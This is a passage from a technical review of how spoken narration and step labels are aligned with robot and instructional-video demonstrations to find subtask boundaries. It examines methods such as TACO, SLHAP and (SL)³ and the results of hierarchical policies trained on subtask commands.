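The narrator may also have been right not to mention closing the cupboard. Someone who thinks of opening, taking and closing as a single act of fetching a plate has no separate subgoal of closing the cupboard, so the omission accurately reflects the intended decomposition. But it looks the same as an omission by someone who had the subgoal and forgot to mention it.

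The number of actions that people name also depends on what researchers ask for. Participants in EPIC-KITCHENS named one action every 4.9 seconds. Perrett and colleagues asked for more detail and collected one about every 2.5 seconds. Their participants also repeated themselves much less, and 81% of the narrations are unique sentences, compared with 15% in EPIC-KITCHENS. However, they described shorter actions, two seconds long on average instead of 3.7, so some of the extra narrations come from dividing the same activity more finely rather than from naming actions that the earlier participants skipped.

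Recipes leave out larger pieces of work. A step such as "chop tomato" omits fetching and washing the tomato and finding a knife and a board. Perrett and colleagues marked this preparation separately and found some for 93% of the recipe steps. It lasted 54 seconds on average, compared with 78 seconds for the step itself. A robot given only the stretches labeled as steps would miss a large part of the work. Preparation for one step can also happen during another, so it doesn't always come immediately before the step it serves.

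Outside observers miss things as well, which is partly why *Ego4D* uses two for each clip. A second observer can describe a visible action that the first one missed, but can't know whether the person in the video thought of it as a step.

### Early and late words

Damen and colleagues compared when their participants spoke with the start and end times that crowd workers later assigned to each action. The narration fell within its own action in 57.4% of cases, after the action had ended in 24.1% and before it had started in 18.5%. Most narrations were no further from their action than a quarter of its length, which is less than a second for an action of average length.

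Even such small errors matter in a busy kitchen. In 30.6% of cases, the narration fell inside a different action. Some of these cases are harmless, because about a quarter of the actions overlap with another, and a phrase can fall within both its own action and the one that overlaps it. But a program that attached each phrase to whatever was happening when it was spoken would often choose the wrong action. The next section describes methods that try to correct the timing.

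These participants were narrating from video. The researchers attribute the late narrations to the time needed to recognize an action before naming it, and suggest that the early ones occurred because narrators could often predict their own actions. A person who speaks while steering a robot has different reasons to be early or late, such as announcing a plan or waiting until a difficult grasp is over. The EPIC-KITCHENS figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the delay in live narration.

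### Talk that matches nothing on the screen

The mismatch is much larger in videos that people make for an audience. HowTo100M is a collection of about 1.2 million instructional YouTube videos with automatic transcripts of what the presenters say. *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video* (Han, Xie and Zisserman, 2022) used a random sample of 80 of these videos, about 10 hours in total, from the food and entertaining categories. Annotators checked every sentence by hand, deciding whether it described anything visible and, if so, correcting its start and end times.

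Only about 30% of the sentences could be matched to something visible in the video (on average, 17 of 61 per video), and only 15% came at the right time. Presenters also described actions in a different order than they performed them, which is harder to correct than a constant delay.

*Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeats these figures and describes other difficulties, such as greetings and pronouns with no clear referent. A sentence like "now put it in there" could match many moments in a cooking video.

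The figures are more useful as a warning about taking step labels from online videos than as an estimate for narrated robot data. YouTube presenters welcome viewers to their channel, which robot operators don't usually do, so there is no reason to expect 70% of operators' speech to be unusable. Presenters also edit their videos and can talk over a shot for as long as they like.

Some of the unmatched sentences are still useful because they explain why the demonstrator took a step. Han and colleagues asked whether a sentence describes something visible, which is the right question for training a system to connect words with pictures. Their examples of speech unrelated to the picture include remarks about how the food tastes and explanations of the consequences of an action. A cook who dusts a board with flour might say that the dough would stick otherwise. No frame shows the dough sticking,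 because the flour prevented it, but the sentence gives the purpose of the step. Similarly, "The sponge has to go on top" matches nothing on the screen in a recording that ends with the pen in the bag, but it is the best evidence of why the sponge moved.

Cleaning a transcript can therefore remove the stated reasons that a study of intention most needs. Li and colleagues used a language model to turn the transcripts of about 370,000 videos into roughly 7 million short steps, instructing it to summarize the main actions and filter out colloquial sentences. The resulting steps are easier to locate in a video, but a reason given in a chatty aside could easily be lost. How much is lost depends on how many of the unmatched sentences concern purpose, which Han and colleagues don't report. A cautious approach would be to keep the original sentences and link them to the steps they explain, even when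 they have no timestamp.

### Failed attempts

An accurate description of what someone did can be a poor guide to what they were trying to do, especially when they failed. A participant in Ajaykumar and Huang's study said they would close the gripper "to grab the block, ah that didn't work so I'm gonna open it". The participant states the aim first, then the outcome and the next action. Someone labeling the video without sound would see only a gripper close beside a block and open again. They could accurately label this "closes gripper next to block", but the participant's subgoal was to grab the block.

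Speech after a failure may also leave out the aim. Another participant explained that "the angle was a little bit too much so it bounced off position". This describes the outcome and its cause, but a learner would have to find the subgoal elsewhere, perhaps in something the person said before trying. Speech before a failed attempt is therefore usually better evidence of the aim than speech after it, which is better evidence of the result. A label that combines the two without recording their order loses this distinction.

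Outcome labels can be useful, as with the hindsight instructions in the previous section. If a failed grasp pushes the block to the left, "push the block to the left" is a correct command for that behavior, and a robot can learn from the pair. But it would be a mistake to read the command as the operator's subgoal, which was to grasp the block. Labeling outcomes can also change where subtasks begin and end. Two missed grasps and a successful one are a single subtask under the *Innata-0* rule, but outcome labels might divide them into two pushes and a grasp.

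Demonstrators probably also say the least during failures, since the teachers in the Sawyer study talked less when things went wrong. Ajaykumar and Huang don't count how often people stated their aim before a failed attempt, so it is hard to say how many failures speech alone would explain. A quick signal, such as the correction pedal used by Shi and colleagues, can at least record that something went wrong, but not what the person wanted instead.

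### Reasons that use later frames

Labelers who write down reasons can also make mistakes because they usually know how the recording ends. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) discusses this problem in driving data. The paper presents a model that writes a short reason before it plans the car's path, trained on recorded drives paired with written reasons. In existing datasets of this kind, the paper finds vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant observations such as sunny weather, and what it calls "causal confusion", where reasons include "causal factors that occur in future time windows". It attributes this confusion to labeling processes that show the entire video without separating the past from the future.

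Suppose a car slows down and a pedestrian steps into the road two seconds later. A labeler who has seen both might write that the car slowed for the pedestrian. NVIDIA is concerned that the model would learn to give reasons it can't observe, because it can't see the pedestrian when it has to decide. The label is also wrong about the driver, who couldn't have been reacting to something that hadn't happened yet.

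NVIDIA's solution is to mark the moment of decision before anyone writes a reason. For most reactions, this is about half a second before the car changes its behavior. Human labelers watch the two seconds before this moment and list anything that might influence the driver. They then watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and write a reason that refers only to items on their list and any relevant route instructions or traffic rules. The labeling tool visibly separates past from future. If nothing on the list explains the decision, the labeler marks the cause as unobserved instead of inventing one. A second person checks each label.

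People label only about a tenth of the data this way. Models such as GPT-5 label the rest, under instructions to look for causes in the earlier two seconds. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form reasons on the soundness of cause and effect. GPT-5 also did the scoring, and it agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time.

A reason can pass all these checks and still not be the driver's. The procedure doesn't include asking the driver, and some of its rules set the reason by convention. For example, when a car is in a queue at a red light, labelers should name the stopped car ahead rather than the light. If the driver saw the light from a distance and started braking for it, that label would be wrong. Two seconds of history may also be too short to include the reason. Someone may slow down because of a sign they passed ten seconds earlier, or because they remember that the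 next corner is sharp.

A ban on later frames would be too strict for tasks like packing a bag. A later event can't explain a driver's reaction, which has to follow its cause, but what people do later is often evidence of what they were planning. If the sponge goes into the bag at the end, it is more likely that the person had set it aside for that purpose, although they may have decided only after packing the pen. A labeler who had to stop watching when the gripper first touched the sponge would avoid the hindsight error but lose this evidence. A better rule would allow later behavior as evidence of a plan, as long as the label records that someone inferred the plan from it.

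## From words to subtask boundaries

A phrase such as "pick up the pen" can't serve as a training label until it is matched to a particular stretch of the recording. Researchers call this matching alignment. Once each phrase is aligned, the start and end of its stretch give the subtask boundaries.

Labeling every segment of a video by hand is slow, so many researchers use weak supervision, or training on partial or imprecise labels. *Hierarchical Action Learning for Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation* (2026) lists four kinds for video: an ordered list of the actions, an unordered set of them, timestamps, and text such as narration.

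Because people speak early, late or not at all, words alone rarely determine a boundary. Alignment methods combine them with other evidence, such as repeated motion, actions that a learned policy can predict, or a language model's predictions of how tasks usually go, and this evidence often determines where the boundary falls. Researchers would have to compare the boundary with the demonstrator's plan to find out whether it is the intended one, but in practice they have used viewers' judgments, simulator records or a corrected copy of the method's own output.

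### Speech times and repeated motion

*Simultaneous Learning of Hierarchy and Primitives for Complex Robot Tasks*, by Mohseni-Kabir, Li and colleagues, uses both the timing of utterances and repetition in the motion to find the boundaries between steps. Their system, SLHAP, learns to rotate a car's tires from a person who names each step while performing it, as in "Screw nut on left hub stud 1". Motion capture equipment records the person's right hand and every movable object. There are eight kinds of step: picking up, putting down, hanging and unhanging a tire, and picking up, putting down, screwing and unscrewing a nut. SLHAP extracts one representative stretch of motion for each kind from the timed utterances and the recorded motion. The robot also asks the person how to group the steps into larger tasks, but SLHAP doesn't use the answers to find boundaries.

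For each step, the program begins with the whole interval from the end of the previous utterance to the start of the next one, because people may not start and stop talking exactly when the step starts and ends. Suppose someone says "pick up nut" from second 2 to second 3, "screw nut" from second 8 to second 9, and "pick up tire" from second 15 to second 16. The section for screwing then runs from second 3 to second 15. This is almost certainly too long, since it probably includes the hand moving to the stud and some of the reach for the tire.

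To trim the section, the program looks for what all the occurrences of screwing have in common:

1. It collects the sections for every occurrence and reduces the motion to one number at each moment, the distance between the hand and the object that the person named (here, the stud).
2. A pattern-finding tool, GrammarViz, turns this curve into a string of symbols and searches for patterns that recur. The results depend heavily on two settings, so the program tries a range of values and gets many candidates.
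3. The program discards any candidate that occurs more often than the person performed the step, and ranks the rest by how consistently they cover the data.
4. After doing the same for the other kinds of step, it chooses one pattern for each so that no two overlap in time and the total score is as high as possible.
5. Among the occurrences of the chosen pattern, it picks the one most similar to the others.

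This works because the movement between steps depends on the steps before and after it. A hand comes to the stud from the table if it has just picked up a nut, or from another stud if it has just unscrewed one. Only the motion of putting the nut on the stud stays the same.

If people always pick up a nut just before screwing it on, this contrast disappears. The trip from the table then recurs as reliably as the screwing itself in the sections for screwing, and it also appears in the sections for picking up the nut. The boundary could lie at the start of the trip, at the end or anywhere in between and fit the data equally well, even with more recordings of the same sequence.

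Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues suggest that the program either treat the two steps as one for now or ask for a short extra demonstration in which they don't occur together. In their own test, they had participants pick up a nut and put it straight back down. In one of the longer tasks, participants also stored the nut on a spare hub instead of on the table.

The motion is just as uninformative about intention. Someone who always picks up a nut and then screws it on may think of this as one step or two. Naming both actions is some evidence that they think of two steps, but the participants had received written descriptions of all eight kinds of step, so they may have named both only because they had read those descriptions.

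Nine people took part in the test. Two of the paper's authors watched a clip of each extracted motion and rejected it only if it failed to accomplish the step or contained more than one step. They accepted 86% of the clips overall, with 100% for large motions, such as picking up a tire, and 66% for small ones, such as screwing and unscrewing. The researchers think this is partly because a mounted tire covers some of the stud, so even one person's movements varied between repetitions.

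The same two judges marked where they thought each step began and ended, and they agreed closely. The program's start and end times differed from theirs by a combined average of 12% of the untrimmed section's length, which would be almost a second and a half for the 12-second section in the example.

The 86% is therefore the share of clips that two of the method's developers found usable, and a clip could pass with some useless travel at either end. The judges applied the same written definitions they had given the participants. Their close agreement suggests that the definitions were clear, but it can't show whether the participants themselves thought of the task as divided that way.

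The method also needs people to name every step. If someone unscrewed a nut without mentioning it, the sections for the steps on either side would both include the unscrewing. The pattern search would probably trim it as a transition, and the robot would have one fewer example to learn from.

### An ordered list without times

A recipe, or a plain list of what happened in a video, has no timestamps. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) showed in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* that such a list, which they call a policy sketch, can still help a machine learn. In their crafting game, the sketches for making planks and for making sticks both begin with "get wood", but the learner isn't told what this means. Each step name has its own policy, which the learner uses in every task whose sketch contains that name. The policy can choose a STOP action, which hands control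 to the next policy on the list. The learner improved by trial and error, with a reward only for finishing the task, so there were no demonstrations to align.

Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018), in *TACO*, added demonstrations. Their method rests on the idea that a moment in the recording probably belongs to "grasp pen" if the policy for grasping the pen would have done what the demonstrator did at that moment. Let s_t be the state and a_t the action at time t, and let π_l be the policy for the l-th name on the list. The program computes

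α(t, l) = π_l(a_t | s_t) × [α(t−1, l−1) × stop_(l−1)(s_t) + α(t−1, l) × (1 − stop_l(s_t))],

where stop_l(s_t) is the probability that the l-th policy stops in state s_t. The quantity α(t, l) adds up the probabilities of all the ways to be in the l-th step at time t. There are two ways to get there: the previous policy has just stopped, or the current one has carried on. The calculation starts in the first step at the first moment, and its final entry covers every possible division of the whole recording.

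Here is a small invented example with six time steps and the list "clear opening", "grasp pen", "drop pen in bag". The two boundaries can go in any two of the five gaps between time steps, which makes ten possible divisions. Suppose the partly trained policies give the demonstrated actions these probabilities:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear opening | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
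| Grasp pen | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Drop pen in bag | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The columns don't have to add up to 1, because each row comes from a separate policy. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that every policy stops with probability ½ at every moment. Every division has two stops and three continuations, so the stop probabilities multiply all ten divisions' probabilities by the same 1/32 and can be left out. Each entry in the next table is then the matching probability from the table above, times the sum of the entry to its left and the entry diagonally up and to the left.

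| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear opening | 0.800 | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.034 | – | – |
| Grasp pen | – | 0.160 | 0.432 | 0.420 | 0.136 | – |
| Drop pen in bag | – | – | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.306 | 0.353 |

For example, the entry for grasping the pen at time step 3 is 0.6 × (0.560 + 0.160) = 0.432. The dashes mark entries that no complete division can pass through, such as clearing the opening at time step 5, which would leave only one time step for the two remaining steps.

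The last entry, 0.353, is the total for all ten divisions. The best division gives two time steps to each name and contributes 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.113, or 32% of the total. Two others, each with one boundary a time step later, contribute 16% each. Over all ten divisions, time step 3 has a 73% chance of belonging to "grasp pen" and a 26% chance of belonging to "clear opening".

TACO trains the policies in these proportions. The action at time step 3 mostly trains the grasping policy, but it also trains the clearing policy a little. The improved policies then give new probabilities, and the boundaries shift. A simpler approach, Viterbi decoding, keeps only the larger of the two terms in the brackets at each entry and traces the best path back from the end. In the example, this would give two time steps to each name, but it would not show that this division was only 32% likely.

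The table also greatly reduces computation. Shiarlis and colleagues tested TACO on a simulated robot arm that dials a PIN on a number pad. With about 200 time steps in a demonstration and four digits in the list, there are about 1.3 million ways to divide the demonstration, but the table has only 800 entries.

In a crafting game, TACO labeled about 96% of time steps correctly. Two versions of a method that first aligns the list to the recording and then trains the policies on the result labeled 41% and 57% correctly. In a simple navigation task, one of these versions labeled 89% of time steps correctly, but its policies still performed poorly because the situations just before and just after a boundary look almost the same but require quite different actions. A few mislabeled time steps there teach one policy to head in two directions from the same place. A high percentage of correct labels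 can therefore hide damaging errors at the boundaries.

The reference labels in these experiments come from simulations in which software performed the tasks. The labels may closely match the program's sequence of steps, but they can't reflect a human's plan because no human demonstrated the tasks.

Steps that always occur together are a problem here too. If "drop pen in bag" follows "grasp pen" in every list, sufficiently flexible policies could fit the actions about equally well with the boundary a little earlier or later. The boundary would then probably fall wherever it makes the actions easiest to predict.

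TACO also assumes that the list is complete and in the right order, and that the steps follow one another without gaps. If a narrator doesn't mention closing a cupboard, the program has to assign the closing to a neighboring step. If the list includes "sponge on top" but the recording ends before anything goes on top, the program still has to assign that step at least one time step. Shiarlis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are "highly structured and dissimilar to natural human communication".

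Narrated videos need something more forgiving. A common tool is dynamic time warping, which looks for the cheapest way to match two sequences without changing the order of either. Ko, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment*, start from the usual formula

C(m, n) = D(m, n) + the smallest of C(m−1, n−1), C(m−1, n) and C(m, n−1),

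where D(m, n) measures how poorly video clip m fits caption n, and C(m, n) is the lowest total cost of matching everything up to that point. On its own, this formula forces every clip and every caption into some match. Ko and colleagues insert blanks between neighboring clips and between neighboring captions, and give every match with a blank the same fixed cost. The path then passes only through real pairs that fit better than this threshold.

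This lets the program skip a caption like "select the correct program" when the presenter says it without showing it. But the threshold is a judgment call, since a strict one will also discard real steps that look unusual. Skipping also doesn't help when presenters describe two actions in the opposite order from how they perform them, because the path can only move forward.

These programs are still in use. *HOI-aware Adaptive Network for Weakly-supervised Action Segmentation* (2026) describes the usual procedure as predicting an action for each frame and then matching the predictions to the ordered list by Viterbi decoding or time warping. Its method improves the predictions by using information about how people handle objects to tell similar actions apart.

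### Narration as a constraint

When narration is timestamped, a program can use the timestamps to limit where each step may fall. *Cross-task weakly supervised learning from instructional videos* (Zhukov, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) does this for CrossTask, a collection of YouTube videos about tasks such as making a latte. Each task has an ordered list of steps from the how-to website wikiHow.

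Their program scores how similar each step name is to the words in every part of the transcript. A presenter may mention steps out of order, as in "before putting the steak on the grill, we clean the grill", so the program picks the in-order assignment of steps to places in the transcript with the highest total similarity. This gives each step an interval, nine seconds long on average, and during training the visual model has to find the step within it. If the presenter mentioned the step half a minute early, the step itself may happen outside the interval.

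Fried, Alayrac and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Segment Actions from Observation and Narration*, used these intervals to train a hidden semi-Markov model. The model treats a video as a series of stretches, each of which is either a named step or background, such as the presenter thanking the viewers. The probability of a video together with one particular division is

∏ P(r_k | r_(k−1)) × Poisson(d_k; λ) × ∏ Normal(x_t; μ, Σ),

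where the outer product runs over the stretches k and the inner one over the seconds t in each stretch. The first factor is the probability that label r_k follows the label before it. The second favors durations d_k close to λ, the typical length for that label. The third favors seconds whose visual and audio features x_t are close to μ, the typical features for that label, with a spread set by Σ. "Hidden" means that nobody supplies the labels during training, and "semi-Markov" that each stretch has an explicit duration. Training adjusts the model to make the videos as probable as possible, summed over all divisions, with a dynamic program much like TACO's.

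The step list limits the model's transitions so that a step can lead only to background or to the next step on the list. Narration adds a penalty to any step label outside its interval. The model uses narration only during training, and at test time it has just the video and the step order.

Fried and colleagues compared the results with annotators' labels. The table gives the percentage of seconds each model labeled correctly, first for only the seconds when a step was under way and then for the whole video.

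| | Correct during steps | Correct overall | Share labeled background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background everywhere | 0.0% | 71.9% | 100% |
| Steps in order with equal lengths, ignoring the video | 8.1% | 55.6% | 73.0% |
| Model with step order | 8.3% | 55.5% | 70.6% |
| Model with narration | 9.6% | 65.7% | 84.6% |
| Model with step order and narration | 15.9% | 61.2% | 73.7% |
| Similar model trained on annotators' labels | 49.4% | 60.5% | 52.4% |

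With only the step order, the model did no better than a rule that spaces the steps evenly without using the video. Narration nearly doubled its accuracy during steps, to 15.9%, so even badly timed speech provided information that the order did not. But training on annotators' labels gave three times that accuracy. The overall figures are a poor guide because most of the footage is background, and a model can score well by predicting only background.

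The model got more of the step seconds right without step order or narration (28.8%), but this doesn't necessarily mean it does better without them. It labeled only 31% of the footage as background, compared with 72% in the annotations, so it had far more chances to get step seconds right. Its groups of similar seconds also had no names, so the researchers used the correct labels to match them to step names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

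These numbers are now useful mainly for comparing order with narration, since the video features come from networks that are many years out of date. The reference labels also have a limit that better features wouldn't remove, because annotators marked where steps from a wikiHow-based list appeared in each video. If a presenter regarded steaming and pouring the milk as a single step, the labels would still show two.

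### Language models as aligners

Since then, much of the matching has moved to models that take in both video and text. *Enrich and Detect* (2025) describes one that adds detail to a text query and then predicts when the described event starts and ends. Part of its training data pairs videos with their narration, which the paper calls "often poorly worded and incomplete".

*HiERO-StepG @ Ego4D Step Grounding Challenge* (2026) uses narration to learn which stretches of video belong together. The model represents stretches with similar narration close to each other, so steps appear as clusters. Given a written description of a step, the system can look for it without having trained on annotated step boundaries. Like the older programs, it requires the steps to occur in strict order. It refines the boundaries in a separate stage.

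*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) gives a general-purpose model frames sampled evenly from the whole video and a written list of steps that it may not change. For each step, the model must give the number of the frame where the step starts and the number of the first frame after it ends. This is TACO's problem posed as a question in plain English. Boundaries can only fall on sampled frames, so with 60 frames from a five-minute video, the possible boundaries would be about five seconds apart.

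*From Videos to Conversations* (2026) describes a method that takes fewer resources and works on narrated videos without annotated steps. A language model extracts the instructions from the subtitles and infers the step boundaries from the subtitle times. The researchers found this sufficient for pairing each turn of a dialogue with a video clip. But the boundaries follow the speech, so any delay between words and actions makes them inaccurate. Starting a clip a few seconds early will hardly bother a viewer, but it may teach a robot that the end of one step is part of the next.

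Accuracy figures for such models need careful interpretation for the same reason. *DenseStep2M* (2026) trains a model on steps that another model annotated, and tests it on 100 videos that people annotated. One of its two measures counts a prediction as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotators' interval is at least 0.3. The test clips average 22.5 seconds, so for a clip of that length, a prediction of equal length could start 12 seconds late and still count as correct. This threshold is reasonable for testing whether a model finds the right part of a video, but it gives little evidence of whether the model can locate where one step ends and the next begins. The reference is again the annotators' division of the video, so a perfect score would show only that the model agrees with viewers.

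### Words for only some demonstrations

Writing step descriptions takes effort even without timestamps, so Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021), in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, asked whether describing the steps in a tenth of the demonstrations would be enough. They used ALFRED, in which a planner generated the demonstrations and crowd workers described the steps. They trained their method, (SL)³, on about 2,000 examples with step descriptions and 19,000 without. Because the descriptions had no timestamps, (SL)³ had to find the subtask boundaries in every example. It also had to generate descriptions for the examples that lacked them.

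(SL)³ has a controller C, which writes the next step description given the overall goal, and an executor E, which turns a description into actions and decides when to stop. For a demonstration d with goal g, step descriptions τ and a division z into segments, the method uses

p(d, g, τ, z) ∝ ∏ [C(τ_s | earlier descriptions, g) × ∏ E(a_i | what came before, τ_s) × E(STOP | what came before, τ_s)],

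where the outer product runs over the segments s and the inner one over the actions a_i in each segment. A segment scores well if the controller would have written that description at that point, and the executor would have responded with those actions and then stopped. Training tries to maximize

Σ log p(d, g, τ̂, z) + Σ log p(d, g, τ, z).

The first sum runs over the demonstrations without descriptions, where τ̂ stands for the descriptions the method has to guess. The second runs over the demonstrations that people described.

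Finding the best descriptions, divisions and network settings all at once is too hard, so the method improves them in turn:

- Segmenting: with the descriptions and networks fixed, a dynamic program finds the best division of each demonstration. It works like the table in the pen example but keeps only the best path.
- Labeling: with the divisions fixed, a separate network looks at the actions in a segment, the actions in the next segment and the goal, and chooses a description. It leaves the descriptions that people wrote alone.
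- Retraining: with both fixed, ordinary training updates the controller, the executor and the labeling network.

In the first round, the executor is untrained and its segments would be meaningless. The researchers therefore start with a simple statistical model that sorts the actions into three hidden states, and they place a boundary wherever the state changes. Older video methods have the same problem. According to *Hierarchical Action Learning for Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation*, one of them starts with segments of equal length and then refines them.

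Sharma and colleagues measured how often the trained policy produced exactly the right sequence of actions for a subtask, ignoring which object it selected. It did so for 56% of subtasks when a tenth of the examples had descriptions, and for 58% when all of them did. Training only on the described tenth gave 52%, so the guessed descriptions for the other examples helped a little. Starting from networks that had not been pretrained on large amounts of text gave 49%.

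Supplying the true alignments during training gave the largest improvement, raising the result to 65%. In this dataset, errors in locating the steps therefore seem to have lowered the result more than missing words did.

(SL)³ did much worse on whole tasks. On its own it completed none, because the demonstrations never show anyone searching for an object. It completed 16% with a navigation module from another system and 40% with a planner that knew the whole scene. The researchers had replaced the crowd workers' detailed directions, such as going to the glass on the table to the left, with general ones like "find a glass". This gave the robot subgoals it could use in another kitchen, but part of the decomposition then came from the researchers rather than the crowd workers.

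The scores compare the policy's actions with the planner's, so they test the boundaries only indirectly. A planner performed the demonstrations, so there is again no human plan for the boundaries to match. The invented descriptions are guesses at what a crowd worker would have written about a segment.

*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for people to describe the demonstrations. A language model takes the goal and the action names as input, without any images, and divides the sequence into labeled pieces of up to five actions. In one example, it divided 44 actions into 13 pieces. A second stage merges neighboring pieces into longer skills.

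The second stage never splits a piece, which makes the search much smaller but means it can't recover a boundary that the language model missed. It favors skills that reproduce the demonstrations well and describe them as briefly as possible. This avoids the useless extremes of treating every action as its own skill or the whole demonstration as a single one. But the stretches worth reusing may differ from the steps anyone intended. If people often carry a knife to the counter and put it down, the method might learn this as one skill whether or not they thought of it as one step.

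### How close are the proposed boundaries?

Chen and colleagues directly tested the timing of boundaries from live narration by comparing those *SuperSuit*'s language model proposed with the annotator's corrected ones. In 100 crate-stacking episodes with four internal boundaries each, the model placed 327 of the 400 boundaries (82%) within one second of the final corrected time. Accounting only for chance variation, the true rate is probably between about 78% and 85%.

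The other 73 boundaries must have affected between 19 and 73 of the 100 episodes. Even a boundary that passed could be wrong by a noticeable amount, since this robot receives 30 commands per second.

The reference times also depend on the proposals, because the annotator started from the model's boundaries. Someone who sees a plausible marker may leave it alone even if they would have put it two seconds later on an empty timeline. The annotator spent 15 seconds correcting each episode, which is less than four seconds per boundary even if none of that time went to the wording. Comparing the proposals with boundaries from a second annotator who had not seen them would show how much starting from the proposals raised the score.

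The figure covers only timing and doesn't count boundaries the model missed or added, so a segmentation with an extra step in every episode could have had the same score. The corrected boundaries also follow the annotator's fixed list of subtasks. If the model placed a boundary exactly where the operator thought one step ended, and the annotator moved it by more than a second to fit the list, the model's boundary would count as an error in the audit.

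## Training policies on subtask labels

Once each stretch of a demonstration is labeled with a phrase, the phrase can serve as an input that specifies which step the robot should carry out or as a target that the robot learns to predict from what it sees, and many systems use it as both.

### Choosing steps and carrying them out

The bag-packing robot of Shi and colleagues, whose operators announced each step aloud, uses the labels in both roles. Its training data are triples (o_t, l_t, a_t): the camera images and joint positions at time t, the command that applied at that time, and the operator's action. The low-level policy π_L learns to reproduce the action by minimizing

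E[loss(π_L(o_t, l_t), a_t)],

where the loss measures how far the predicted joint positions are from the recorded ones. This is behavior cloning with one extra input. If the sponge and the pen are both within reach, the command tells the policy which one to pick up.

The high-level policy π_H learns to predict the command from the images, by minimizing

E[−log π_H(l_(t+δ) | o_(t−k), …, o_t)].

π_H receives up to four images spaced one second apart because a single view can fit several commands. When the scoop is near a food container, for example, "tilt the scoop down" and "go a bit higher" both make sense. A language model turns every command in the dataset into a vector. π_H also outputs a vector, and commands whose vectors are closer to it are more probable. The robot carries out the most probable command, so on its own it can only choose among commands that people have already used.

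The δ in the formula shifts the labels so that each command starts slightly earlier than it did for the operator. Suppose an operator takes four seconds to pick up the sponge and then begins "put the sponge in the bag". For the last half second of the grasp, the sponge is already in the gripper, but the label is still "pick up the sponge". A policy trained on that label would learn to order a grasp when the robot is already holding the sponge. If δ is half a second, the label for those images is "put the sponge in the bag" instead. The half second is only an illustration, since Shi and colleagues describe their shift as a small margin. The shift matters because the system asks for a new command only every four seconds, so a missed switch can leave the robot following the old command until the next request.

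### Results with and without commands

Shi and colleagues compared this system with a single policy, ACT, which learned from the same recordings without any commands. Each policy had 20 trials per task. The table gives success rates, except in the last row, which gives the share of candies wiped off a plate.

| | With subtask commands | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Bag: one item packed | 65% | 25% |
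| Bag: two items | 20% | 0% |
| Bag: three items | 0% | 0% |
| Trail mix: one ingredient | 55% | 60% |
| Trail mix: two ingredients | 35% | 20% |
| Trail mix: three ingredients | 20% | 5% |
| Plate and sponge picked up | 85% | 80% |
| Candies removed | 60% | 55% |

The gap on the first bag item is eight trials out of 20, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The other gaps in success rates are four trials or fewer, and the policy without commands succeeded in one more trial on the first trail-mix ingredient. Shi and colleagues expected hierarchy to matter more in later stages, after errors have accumulated. The trail-mix results fit that expectation, but in bag packing the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20 and then to zero, because neither policy ever packed all three items.

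The system with commands also had a second network, with its own pretrained vision model and a few seconds of memory, so its advantage can't be credited entirely to the commands. A separate test came closer to isolating the effect of the wording. The researchers numbered the 1,054 different commands in the bag-packing data and had the high-level policy predict a number instead of a language vector. Performance fell, and the policy sometimes produced unreasonable commands. They suggest that language vectors help because similar commands have similar vectors, so practice with one carries over to the other. Almost 200 of the commands appear only once or twice, and a policy can learn little about them if each is just a number. This benefit depends on the phrases being similar in the right ways, which is possible even if they describe the operators' plans inaccurately.

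The most impressive gains came from adding spoken corrections, without training on new robot motion. People watched the robot work and told it what to do when it went wrong. The researchers then retrained only the high-level policy on about 2,000 of these spoken segments, 5% of the number in the original data. Success at each stage of bag packing rose by 20 to 45 percentage points, and the retrained policy began issuing its own corrections, such as "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag.

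A fixed script of commands, which followed the best sequence the researchers had seen the robot use, had a success rate up to 30 percentage points below that of the original high-level policy. The script did worse because it continued even when a step had failed.

### Finer labels when the robot works alone

Several newer systems put both jobs in one network. In simplified form, the network that Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, train on two-armed manipulation computes

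p(subtask, action | images, task) = p(subtask | images, task) × p(action | images, subtask).

The two factors correspond to the high-level and low-level policies. Other systems predict the subtask only during training, in the hope that a network that can label the current step will also track the task better.

Chen and colleagues tested that idea with *SuperSuit*. They trained two versions of a policy on the same 110 demonstrations per task, and one version also learned to predict the human-checked subtask label. In 20 trials on each of three tasks, the version trained with labels succeeded as often as the other at picking and placing (17 times each), once more at collecting blocks (13 versus 12) and twice more at stacking crates (10 versus 8). Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit is "unestablished". Each result comes from a single training run and the best of three saved versions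 of the policy. Reliably distinguishing success rates of 40% and 50%, as in stacking crates, would take nearly 400 trials with each policy.

In *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition*, Chiu and Chu (2026) tested policies on four sets of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. A policy trained only on task instructions succeeded 68.1% of the time. Mixing in descriptions of individual steps raised this to 72.5%, and also training the policy to recognize which of four stages it was in raised it to 77.3%. On the longest tasks, the descriptions alone did not help (success went from 48.0% to 46.5%), but adding stage recognition raised it to 63.5%.

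Chiu and Chu then replaced the step descriptions with labels such as "Task 1. Step 2", keeping everything else the same. Success fell from 77.3% to 70.5%, so the wording mattered here too. As in the bag-packing test, part of the reason may be that numbered labels don't show which steps are similar across tasks, while a description such as "Close the gripper to pick the milk" resembles those of steps in many other tasks.

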